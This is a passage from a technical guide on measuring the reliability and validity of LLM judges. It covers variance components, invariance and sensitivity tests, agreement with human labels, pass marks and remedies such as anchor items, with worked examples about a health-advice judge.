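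Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax models on three sets of pairwise comparisons and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between neighbouring versions. The largest of the nine changes was 2.2 percentage points. This seems to contradict the audit, but it is weak evidence that a newer MiniMax model would give the same scores from 1 to 10. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers doesn't measure a judge's severity, because a harsher judge can lower both scores and still pick the same winner. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean identical verdicts, since a new version can correct some errors and make others.

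### Telling the four influences apart

The ICC alone doesn't show which influence is affecting it, but the variances used to calculate it narrow down the possibilities. The table compares these variances for the examples in this section and for a panel whose judging really is worse.

| Situation | Item variance | Judge variance | Residual variance | Consistency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
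| Starting point | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Items of similar quality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Larger errors | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the item variance is shared error | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unequal severity | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| New version of one of five models halfway through | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

If the ICC is lower than in a pilot, the researcher should first compare the item and residual variances with those from the pilot. A smaller item variance with the same residual variance points to range restriction, while a larger residual variance means the models disagree more about particular items. It's best to make this comparison separately for each kind of item, so that differences between kinds don't inflate the item variance.

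Next, the researcher compares the judges' averages and standard deviations. The researcher can also plot each judge's scores against the other judges' average to see whether that judge's severity changes with quality.

The residuals (the part of each score that neither the item nor the judge's severity explains) can reveal groups of models that make similar errors. Each item's residuals add up to zero, so with five judges, the correlation between two judges' residuals is about −0.25 on average. If the residuals of two models from one company correlate at 0.40, those models share errors that the other three don't.

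Errors common to the whole panel disappear from these residuals because they are part of each item's average. Finding them requires human scores, preferably from two people working independently. The researcher subtracts the first person's scores from model A's and the second person's from model B's, then calculates the covariance of the differences. True quality cancels out, and the two people's errors are unrelated, so the covariance estimates the variance of the error that the models share.

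In the shared-error example, the covariance would be about 1, half of the apparent item variance of 2. With 200 items and an error variance of 0.5 in the human scores, the covariance would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.3. The method can't detect a bias that the people share with the models, and it can overestimate shared error if the models use a narrower range of the scale than the people do.

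To detect the effect of version changes, the researcher needs to store the date and the exact model identifier, rather than an undated name, with every score. The researcher can then check whether a judge's average changes when the identifier does. Each version should score the same items, because otherwise the average could change if the items were easier or harder. A later section covers the remedies Sunkavalli tested, including how many items this takes.

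## Testing whether scores change when quality changes

The judge that gives every reply a 7 has zero repeat noise at every temperature. Reordering the criteria or adding a paragraph about gardening doesn't change its scores, so it passes an equivalence test at any margin. But it also gives a 7 to a reply that recommends ten times the safe dose of ibuprofen.

The ICC would reveal a panel of such judges, but only because it is undefined when scores never vary. If all the models instead scored replies by length, giving a 3 for 50 words and a 9 for 300, their scores would differ between replies but match between models, so the ICC would be close to 1. The same would happen if they all scored by fluency. The ICC can't detect these errors because the models share them.

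All the checks so far keep the reply the same and change how it is judged. To find out whether the scores measure the construct, the researcher also has to change the reply's quality and see whether the score changes.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues propose a test with two halves. One set of edits preserves the construct, so the verdict should stay the same. The other set changes the construct, so the verdict should change. The results are the judge's invariance, S, and its sensitivity, R:

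S = construct-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged / all construct-preserving edits

R = construct-changing edits that change the verdict / all construct-changing edits

As with irrelevant context, which set an edit belongs to depends on the criterion. For example, a colder style changes a reply's tone but not its accuracy. The size of an edit doesn't determine which set it belongs to, since changing 400 mg to 4,000 mg adds only one zero, while rewording a whole paragraph may change nothing that matters. If the judge returns numbers, it makes sense to count a change towards R only if the score moves in the right direction.

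The constant judge has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Every combination in between is also possible, because the two sets of edits don't overlap. For example, a judge could keep its verdict after 90% of the edits in the first set and change it after any percentage of those in the second. High invariance therefore doesn't guarantee any sensitivity. The two could still be correlated in real judges, so both have to be measured.

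R means little without S, because a judge that changes its verdict at random, equally often after both kinds of edit, has an R equal to 1 − S. Only the amount by which R exceeds 1 − S is evidence of sensitivity. The smaller of S and R is 0 for both of the extreme judges above, so Chen and colleagues' argument that no single number can separate a valid judge from a degenerate one seems too strong. But a single number doesn't show which half of the test a judge failed.

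The researcher also has to decide how large a change in score counts as a change of verdict, and this affects S and R in opposite directions. Suppose two judges get these results:

| Judge | Smallest change that counts | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| A | 2 points | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 point | 0.92 | 0.60 |

B is the better judge when A's threshold is raised until its S matches B's. With a threshold of one point for both, A looks more sensitive, but its scores also move after 30% of the neutral edits. Comparing R at different levels of S ignores how often each judge's scores move when quality hasn't changed.

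*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) demonstrates this trade-off using ten tasks with five requirements each. It compared answers that met the same requirements or different numbers of them. With a stricter prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate of false preferences between equally good answers fell from 0.258 to 0. But the judge also detected a one-requirement difference only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it declared ties instead. If the test had included only equally good answers, the stricter prompt would have looked like a clear improvement.

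Repeat noise also lowers S. Suppose two identical requests give different scores 54% of the time, as in an earlier example, and any change in a single score counts. S will then be about 0.46 even if the neutral edits have no effect. Averaging several scores for each version of the reply reduces this problem.

### What seven judges missed

Chen and colleagues ran the test on judgments of whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened what the sentence covered, for example by turning "some" into "all" or a single observation into a general rule. Others made it more certain by removing a "may", adding a word such as "substantially", or dropping the conditions under which the effect appeared. The neutral edits changed things like formatting, register and clause order.

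One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people decided whether each edit changed the claim, without knowing which sentence was the original. They agreed on 85% of labels. By majority vote, they found that 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate the claim did so.

Chen and colleagues turned the seven judges' grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the verdicts changed after about 5% of the neutral edits and 32% of the exaggerations. The judges clearly responded to the exaggerations, but missed about two in three.

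| Judge | Same grade when repeated | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 83% | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 100% | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 98% | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Claude Haiku was the least repeatable judge but also the most sensitive. Someone who chose a judge by how repeatable its scores were would have rejected Claude Haiku first and might have picked Llama 4 Scout, which missed more than 90% of the exaggerations.

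All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had been made broader (average R = 0.383) than when it had been made more certain (0.262). Removing a hedge was the hardest edit to detect (0.210). This is worrying for judging medical advice, because a judge like these could easily give the same accuracy score to a reply that calls a combination of drugs "usually safe for a day or two" and one that calls it "safe".

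The sensitivity of 0.319 may not hold for LLM judges in general. The study covers one main construct, and its judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The edits were also small, typically changing a sentence's length by about 5%, and a larger exaggeration would be easier to detect.

The comparison between judges isn't at exactly equal S either, because the cut-offs guaranteed only a minimum of 0.90 and the actual values ran from 0.906 to 0.979. Nemotron's R is slightly higher than Gemini's, but Gemini's scores moved after about a third as many neutral edits as Nemotron's did. GLM's grades offered only two usable cut-offs, so these data don't show how sensitive it would be at an S of 0.91.

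Chen and colleagues predict that voting across repeated requests or several judges would raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, averaging repeats would make the health judge's scores steadier without making it any better at detecting a missing warning.

### Making edits that people agree on

The neutral edits were harder to make than the exaggerations. Only 96 of the 190 passed the annotators' review. Two of the five kinds, both of which made sentences longer, had no edits that passed.

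Part of the problem was that the model writing the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which look like filler but add a claim about how established the finding is. In the first batch, a majority of annotators thought the padding had changed the claim or its strength in 31 of 46 sentences. Three rewrites of the prompt failed to stop this, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46.

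Removing those phrases didn't make the annotators agree, though. Some edits explained a term the sentence already used, as in "ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller". One annotator thought 32 of the 46 new sentences had changed what was claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Agreement on both kinds of edit was below the preset minimum, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds instead of going with the majority.

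That was the right decision, but the final S might have looked worse without it. S is based only on changes in formatting, register and clause order, and more than half of the remaining edits are changes in register. It therefore doesn't show whether padding, one of the best-known ways to influence judges, would change their verdicts.

A model is a poor substitute for the annotators in checking edits. In an early version of the study, an edit counted only if the checking model labelled it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more certain. Its output identified the change each time but described it as unimportant. Keeping only the edits that one model can detect would have made the judges look more sensitive than they are.

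For edits that lower quality, the main choice is how much damage to do. Walsh and Ivan found that their scoring system gave answers to the wrong question large penalties, often the lowest possible score, while spelling errors had no noticeable effect until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. That pattern is right for a test of personal skills. But an answer to the wrong question is easy to detect, and a system that catches it could still miss a subtle error. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, all three judges detected every five-requirement gap, but the weakest detected only 61% of one-requirement gaps.

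It's therefore best to damage each reply in several steps, such as removing one warning, then two, then three. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) does this with drone images of power lines. It calculates the rank correlation between the severity of the damage and the average drop in score, which is 1 if every step lowers the average further. The researcher should also report the drop in points, because even drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points would give a perfect correlation. With only three steps, a judge whose average scores were in random order would get a perfect correlation one time in six.

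Subtle omissions are especially hard to produce. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) planted errors in 2,092 pairs of answers and allowed up to three attempts to make each error subtle enough. The attempts failed for 431 items, 254 of which were critical omissions. Excluding all 431 changed no judge's result by more than 2.4 percentage points in any condition. Comparing results with and without such items is a useful check to copy.

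For the health judge, a researcher could start with 100 replies that score in the middle of the scale, so that scores can rise or fall. The researcher makes one neutral edit and one harmful edit to each reply, and two clinicians confirm the effect of each edit without knowing which version is the original. If R is about 0.30, 100 harmful edits give it a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. As with insertions, adding more replies is better than making more edits to the same ones. Some edits should also improve a reply, because a judge that lowers its score whenever a text looks altered would pass a test with only harmful edits.

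### Comparing the scores with human judgments

An edit test shows whether a score changes when quality changes, but not whether a 6 is the right score for a reply. The researcher needs a human reference to check that, meaning scores or labels from people for the same items.

A judge can give repeatable scores and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their average scores correlated with those of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the low correlations. Both models are old and small, and current judges would probably agree better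 with people.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same problem in a much larger audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 pairwise verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an alpha of 0.992 between identical runs on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, but it also had the strongest position bias. A judge unaffected by answer order should choose each position half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. Qwen was 19 percentage points away from that, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an alpha of 0.988, was 12.5 points away.

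Position bias of this kind can't affect a judge that scores one reply at a time, but the audit's accuracy results are relevant to any judge. On JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer, Qwen's alpha between runs was 0.979, but its chance-corrected agreement with the labels (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.289. MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.878, but agreed more closely with the labels, with a kappa of 0.715.

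On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 0.34 to 0.41 lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this difference to chance agreement, which can't be the whole explanation. If A, B and a tie are equally common verdicts, chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, which is well above any of the judges' kappas.

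The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points. Kappa is still the better measure to report, but researchers should calculate both figures from the same items before attributing the gap to chance.

The reference also has to measure the quality that the judge is supposed to assess. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that their ranking means little, but its JudgeBench kappa of 0.283 is poor. A judge's success at predicting which reply people like is therefore weak evidence that it can tell which reply is medically correct.

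#### When the human labels are unreliable

Errors in human scores limit how well even a perfect judge can agree with them:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the human scores)

If one clinician's scores have a reliability of 0.50, a perfect judge would correlate with them at about 0.71. The average of three such clinicians has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which raises the limit to 0.87. A correlation of 0.65 would therefore be close to the limit if the judge is compared with one clinician, but well short of it if the judge is compared with the average of three.

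Researchers often estimate the limit by comparing each rater with the average of the others. Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, did this with eight experts who rated 80 summaries of biomedical research. The average correlation was 0.82, while a panel of three LLM judges correlated with the experts at 0.87. As Baumgärtel and colleagues point out, this doesn't make the panel more reliable than an expert, because they used the median of the three judges, which removes some noise, but compared the experts one at a time.

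*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM judge with a particularly good human reference, physicians' scores on a nine-attribute instrument that physicians had already tested for scoring AI summaries of patient records. The median of seven runs of OpenAI's o3-mini had an ICC of 0.818 with the median of seven physicians, close to the 0.867 that physicians reached on the instrument.

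The ICC's 95% interval, from 0.772 to 0.854, is surprisingly narrow for a test set of 40 summaries. The researchers probably treated the scores for different attributes as separate items. If so, differences between the attributes' average scores could have raised the ICC, as pooling different benchmarks does. An ICC for each attribute would be more informative.

Judges can again agree with people more closely about systems than about individual texts. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret remarks from interviews with teachers. The judge's scores followed the broad pattern of human ratings across the models, but its scores for faithfulness and correctness often differed from people's views of particular remarks, especially when the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. Some of this disagreement may be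 about definitions. The human raters scored accuracy of interpretation, nuance and coherence, and only coherence shared a name with one of the judge's criteria. It was also where the judge agreed with people best. People rated only 12 interpretations per model, so even the agreement about models is fairly weak evidence.

#### When surface features predict the labels

Even reliable human labels make a poor test if a judge can match them without assessing the quality they are meant to measure. Chen and colleagues trained simple models on surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, to predict which of two answers was labeled better. On four public benchmarks with paired answers, the models were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on human votes from MT-Bench, at 67.4%.

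RewardBench tried to prevent this by limiting the length of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this only reversed the pattern, and always picking the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did better by including each answer in several styles, and the simple models scored 54.7% on it.

Labels that can be predicted from surface features such as length aren't necessarily wrong, since people may prefer longer answers because they contain more. But a judge's 70% agreement with such labels is much weaker evidence that it can assess quality than it would be if surface features didn't predict them. The fair baseline is therefore the accuracy of the best simple model that uses those features, rather than 50%.

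With scores, a researcher can use a partial correlation, which removes the part of the agreement that length can explain. Suppose the health judge's completeness scores correlate with clinicians' scores at 0.60 and with word count at 0.60, and the clinicians' scores correlate with word count at 0.50. Then:

partial correlation = (0.60 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.43

So the judge's scores contain some information about completeness beyond length. The true figure could be higher than 0.43, because complete replies tend to be longer and the calculation also removes the part of completeness that goes with length.

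### Whether separate criteria measure different things

The health judge returns five scores, which is useful only if they measure five different qualities. If its safety scores actually measure overall quality, they may still agree with clinicians' safety scores, because safe replies are often good in other ways. Under a test that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, the judge's safety scores should correlate more strongly with clinicians' safety scores than with clinicians' scores for tone or clarity. Psychologists call such a result discriminant evidence.

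Baumgärtel and colleagues ran this comparison on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. On average, the panel's scores for a criterion had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores for the same criterion and 0.85 with the experts' scores for the other criteria. The researchers conclude that the panel measured one overall quality instead of four separate ones.

That may be true, but the criteria would almost certainly have correlated in their data anyway, because the summaries came from two excellent systems and two poor ones. On every criterion, the experts gave the two best systems over 4 out of 5 and the worst one less than 2.3. If differences between systems account for 85% of the variance in each set of scores, even criteria that are otherwise unrelated will correlate at about 0.85. Calculating the correlations within each system avoids this problem. Baumgärtel and colleagues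 say that the panel agreed with experts much less within systems, so the high overall figure is weak evidence that the panel can separate similar summaries.

The same problem appears in a study of Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare models' answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the judges, was above 0.93. Such a high correlation is odd for completeness and conciseness, since adding detail often improves one and harms the other.

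However, the answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a very weak model will do badly on every criterion. The rubric also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. The judges gave all the scores in one output, so earlier scores could have influenced later ones. Scoring three of the criteria separately changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the models largely the same, which suggests that the single output wasn't the main cause.

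Feuer and colleagues also tested whether each judge's overall verdict followed from its scores on the five criteria. A regression on those scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off. They interpret a high unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric.

Part of it has simpler causes. The rubric required the judges to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, and a regression with fixed weights can't capture that. The program also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a score, which happened for 13% to 21% of the DeepSeek judge's scores with reasoning turned off. GPT-4o-mini's 26% is more credible, because extraction almost never failed for that judge in the one setting with a reported failure rate.

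Edits provide stronger discriminant evidence than correlations do, because the researcher can change one quality at a time. For the health judge, the expected changes might look like this:

| Edit to the reply | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "400 mg" to "4,000 mg" | lower | same | same | same | lower |
| Delete the advice on when to see a doctor | same | lower | same | same | lower |
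| Put the sentences in a confusing order | same | same | lower | same | same |
| Replace a friendly opening with a curt one | same | same | same | lower | same |

A judge with a strong halo effect would lower all five scores in every row. Some edits should affect two criteria, since a dangerous dose is both inaccurate and unsafe. Clinicians should therefore fill in the table before anyone sees the judge's scores.

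*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) used this approach on programs and their documentation. Deleting the description of what a piece of code does and what it returns lowered the models' scores for the documentation by 0.300 to 0.463, while their scores for the code changed by less than 0.020. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, at least when the damage is in the documentation. The scores were much less sensitive to damage in the code. So even if a researcher shows that the health judge's tone score responds only to changes in tone, they still have to test the safety score separately.

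## Setting pass marks, acting on failures and reporting

Whether a judge's results are good enough depends on how the scores will be used. An ICC of 0.50 can be more than enough for one study, while 0.80 is too low for another. Labels such as "good" don't reflect this difference, so it's better to work out how much error is acceptable in the study and set the pass marks from that.

### From the use of the scores to a pass mark

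The first step is to convert the ICC into points. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score:

standard error = SD of the scores × √(1 − ICC)

If the health judge's accuracy scores have an SD of 1.5 and a single-judge agreement ICC of 0.80, the standard error is 1.5 × √0.20, or 0.67 points. The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, so two replies must differ by 1.96 × √2 × 0.67, or about 1.9 points, before the difference exceeds noise at the 95% level. Noise could easily explain the gap between a 6 and a 7, even though an ICC of 0.80 is "good" by Koo and Li's cut-offs and "excellent" by Cicchetti's.

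The researcher can also start from the precision a study needs and calculate the minimum ICC. A study that has to distinguish single replies one point apart needs a standard error of at most 0.36 points, which with the same SD means an ICC of at least 0.94. If one judge scores both replies, its severity cancels out, so the formula should use the consistency ICC instead.

A study that ranks chatbots by their averages can tolerate much more error in each score. Suppose one judge scores two chatbots on 200 questions with a consistency ICC of 0.50. The standard error is 1.06 points for a single score but about 0.11 for the gap between the two averages. That would be small enough to distinguish chatbots half a point apart, as long as the errors are independent from question to question.

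Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around a judge's scores are often too narrow. A model that favours chatbot A's style will favour it on every question, and adding questions won't remove that bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that these intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because the intervals get narrower while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stays the same.

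For example, suppose the gap between the chatbots has a standard error of 0.11 from the choice of questions and repeat noise, and varies between judge models with an SD of 0.30. With one judge model, the total standard error is √(0.11² + 0.30²) = 0.32. Using ten times as many questions would lower it only to 0.30, while averaging over three judges would lower it to about 0.21.

Decisions about single items require the most stable scores. If a reply needs a safety score of 6 to pass and the standard error is 0.67, a reply that deserves a 6.5 will fail about 23% of the time. The researcher can raise the cut-off if passing unsafe replies is the greater worry. With a cut-off of 7.1, a reply that deserves exactly a 6 passes only 5% of the time, but one that deserves a 7 fails more than half the time. The better cut-off depends on how harmful it is to pass an unsafe reply compared with failing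 a safe one.

A reliability coefficient doesn't measure how often pass/fail decisions are right. The dependability index takes the pass mark into account and runs from 0 to 1, so it's easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision. Zhu calculated it for Claude Haiku's verdicts on short science answers, with pass marks of four to seven correct claims out of ten. The decisions were right for 90% to 96% of the answers, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. For the error-free labels, the index was 0.54 to 0.68.

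The researcher needs human labels and two error rates, one for false passes and one for false fails. Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark based on its verdicts would let too many answers through. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five would probably help more than any amount of averaging.

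### Running a pilot before fixing the thresholds

How the scores will be used determines how much error is acceptable, but not whether the judge can stay within that limit. Zhu and Zhang set their requirement in advance, then found that they couldn't meet it even with hundreds of samples per measurement. A pilot would have shown this before they committed to the requirement.

For the health judge, a pilot could have three models score 50 replies under five orders of the criteria, twice each, which takes 1,500 requests. The replies should vary in quality about as much as those in the main study. The researcher first writes down the largest acceptable error, then uses the pilot to find a design that stays within it, and fixes the design and the pass marks before collecting the main data.

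If no affordable design is good enough, the researcher should change the judge or make a weaker claim rather than change the pass mark. Similarly, Camuffo and colleagues recommend preregistering the scoring procedure, because scoring with an LLM is so cheap that a researcher can keep trying prompts until one produces the desired result.

### Deciding what to average over

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests, extends the ICC to several sources of error at once. It splits the variance of the scores into a part for each source and each interaction between sources. The researcher can then calculate how reliable the average score would be with more models, more orders or more repeats. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, stresses that the right fix depends on which source of error is largest.

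Suppose the pilot gives these variances for accuracy:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between replies | 2.00 |
| Models' severity | 0.50 |
| Average effect of the order | 0.08 |
| Reply × model (models disagree about particular replies) | 0.64 |
| Reply × order (the order affects replies differently) | 0.37 |
| Repeats of the same request | 0.36 |

A full analysis also includes the interaction between models and orders and a three-way interaction. They are zero here to keep the arithmetic short. If each reply gets R requests in total, spread evenly over M models and O orders, the error that matters for comparing replies is:

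relative error variance = 0.64 / M + 0.37 / O + 0.36 / R

For absolute scores, the error also includes 0.50 / M + 0.08 / O. As with the ICC, reliability is the variance between replies divided by the sum of that variance and the error. The table compares different ways of allocating six requests per reply.

| Models | Orders | Requests per reply | Reliability for comparing replies | Reliability for absolute scores |
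|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Repeating an identical request six times barely helps. Even unlimited repeats would raise the reliability for comparing replies only to 0.66, because they reduce only the 0.36, not the 0.64 or the 0.37. Using a new order for each request costs nothing extra, so there is little reason to send the same order twice except when testing repeat noise.

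*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a longer worked example using simulated scores for 120 emails by learners of English. Repeated scores from one model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median alpha of 0.93. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when differences between models and prompt wordings counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four requests spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

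Kishore chose the variances in that simulation, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how real models behave. But the variances that *LLM Judges as Raters* reports for real essay scores lead to a similar conclusion. By the same calculation, one score has a reliability of 0.72 for comparing essays on the same topic. Three requests to one model raise this to 0.77, and one request to each of three models raises it to 0.88.

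Messing found the same priority in a safety benchmark, where three judges rated 141 chatbot responses. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Noise between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one judge and one prompt, a design with three judges and three prompts reduced the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, which cost 120 times as much, reduced it by only another 5%.

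These projections are rough when the pilot uses only a few models. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in severity between three models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. A researcher can avoid most of this uncertainty by limiting the conclusions to the models in the panel, as with fixed judges in an ICC. Like an ICC, the calculation can't detect errors that all the models share.

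### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Each kind of failure has its own remedy, and using the wrong one wastes money.

| Failure | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | Average several requests | Errors the judge makes every time |
| Order effects | Average over balanced or random orders | Influence of scoring the criteria together |
| Irrelevant context changes the scores | Remove the text from the prompt | Irrelevant features of the reply itself |
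| Halo | Score each criterion in a separate request | Criteria that the judge can't distinguish |
| Severity | Correct the scores using human-scored anchor items | Disagreement about particular items |
| A new model version | Rescore a fixed set of anchor items | Shifts too small for the set to detect |
| Low sensitivity to quality | Change the rubric or the judge, or use people | Depends on the new test results |

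Averaging repeated scores makes them more stable but does little for their accuracy. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the 12 judges had a reliability of at least 0.80 across repeats with a single request, and the other three reached that level when two requests were averaged. But even the best judge usually had larger errors than a second trained rater.

Sunkavalli also tested remedies for severity, halo and version changes. These tests came after the main analysis and weren't specified in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the audit's planned results.

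To correct a judge's severity, the researcher has people score a sample of anchor items, then adds the average gap between their scores and the judge's to all of the judge's scores. If clinicians give 30 replies an average of 6.8 and the health judge gives them 6.0, the researcher adds 0.8 points to every score from the judge. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000 before correction. It fell to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first ten.

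Matching the spread of the human scores as well reduced the error to 154, but the difference from the simpler correction was within the margin of error. Matching the whole distribution gave a larger error of 178 because it fitted chance features of the 100 anchors.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. Nova Lite was the harshest of the cheap judges, and at a pass mark of 600 it wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by their human scores. Correcting the judge with 100 anchors reduced these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so it still got 26% of the essays wrong.

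Some of those errors may be in the human scores, which came from essay-practice websites. Still, Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make such decisions unassisted, and the evidence supports that. An offset moves all the scores up or down together, so it can't correct a judge that ranks the essays differently than people do.

When six cheap judges scored each criterion of 125 essays in a separate request, median halo, measured as before by the correlation left between criteria, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It fell for five of the six judges. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate. When a judge gives all its scores in one output, random errors can also make them rise or fall together. Separate requests would remove that correlation even if the judge applied the criteria no more accurately. With separate requests, the health judge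 also needs five times as many calls, so researchers might reserve them for criteria they interpret separately.

To detect a version change, the researcher has the old and new versions score the same anchor items and tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. The smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift, a researcher needs roughly:

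number of anchors = 8 × (SD of the score differences / smallest shift that matters)²

If the differences have an SD of 1 point and a half-point shift matters, 32 replies are needed. It's best to score them at the start of the study and keep the results, since a provider may withdraw the old version. Human scores are needed only to correct a shift to a human standard, not to detect it. In a simulation of the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases.

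None of these remedies makes a judge detect a missing warning. If the edit test shows low sensitivity, the researcher can rewrite the rubric to mention warnings or try a stronger model. Either change creates a new judge, so the researcher has to run the checks again. If sensitivity stays low, people should score that criterion.

### Published reporting proposals

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol with five steps:

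1. Report agreement with human labels after correcting for chance.
2. Measure position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If agreement between repeats exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

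The protocol is cheap to run, and its last step would have caught the two very repeatable but biased judges in the audit. But the thresholds don't depend on how a study will use the verdicts. A position bias just under 0.10 means the judge picks the first position almost 60% of the time (or just over 40%), which could easily decide a close comparison if the study shows each pair in only one order. The protocol also doesn't measure severity or disagreement between models, and it repeats requests only at temperature 0, which can hide a judge's uncertainty.

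The "judge datasheet" in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* describes a judge's errors in more detail. It reports "dark current", the rate at which a judge prefers one of two identical or empty answers. This was 67% for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for two larger Qwen models. It also reports false preferences between different answers of equal quality, sensitivity to real differences, and the effect of a stricter instruction about ties.

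The datasheet's most useful feature is that it separates two kinds of false preference. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always picked a winner between equally good answers. It chose the same answer in both orders in 45% of the pairs, and the same position in 53%. Showing both orders cancels the preference for a position but not the preference for an answer. The datasheet contains no human scores, so it doesn't measure whether a judge agrees with people.

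Both proposals are for pairwise judges. A researcher with a rubric judge can reorder the criteria instead of swapping the answers, and can test the judge on an empty reply instead of a pair of identical answers. The empty reply should get the lowest score for completeness.

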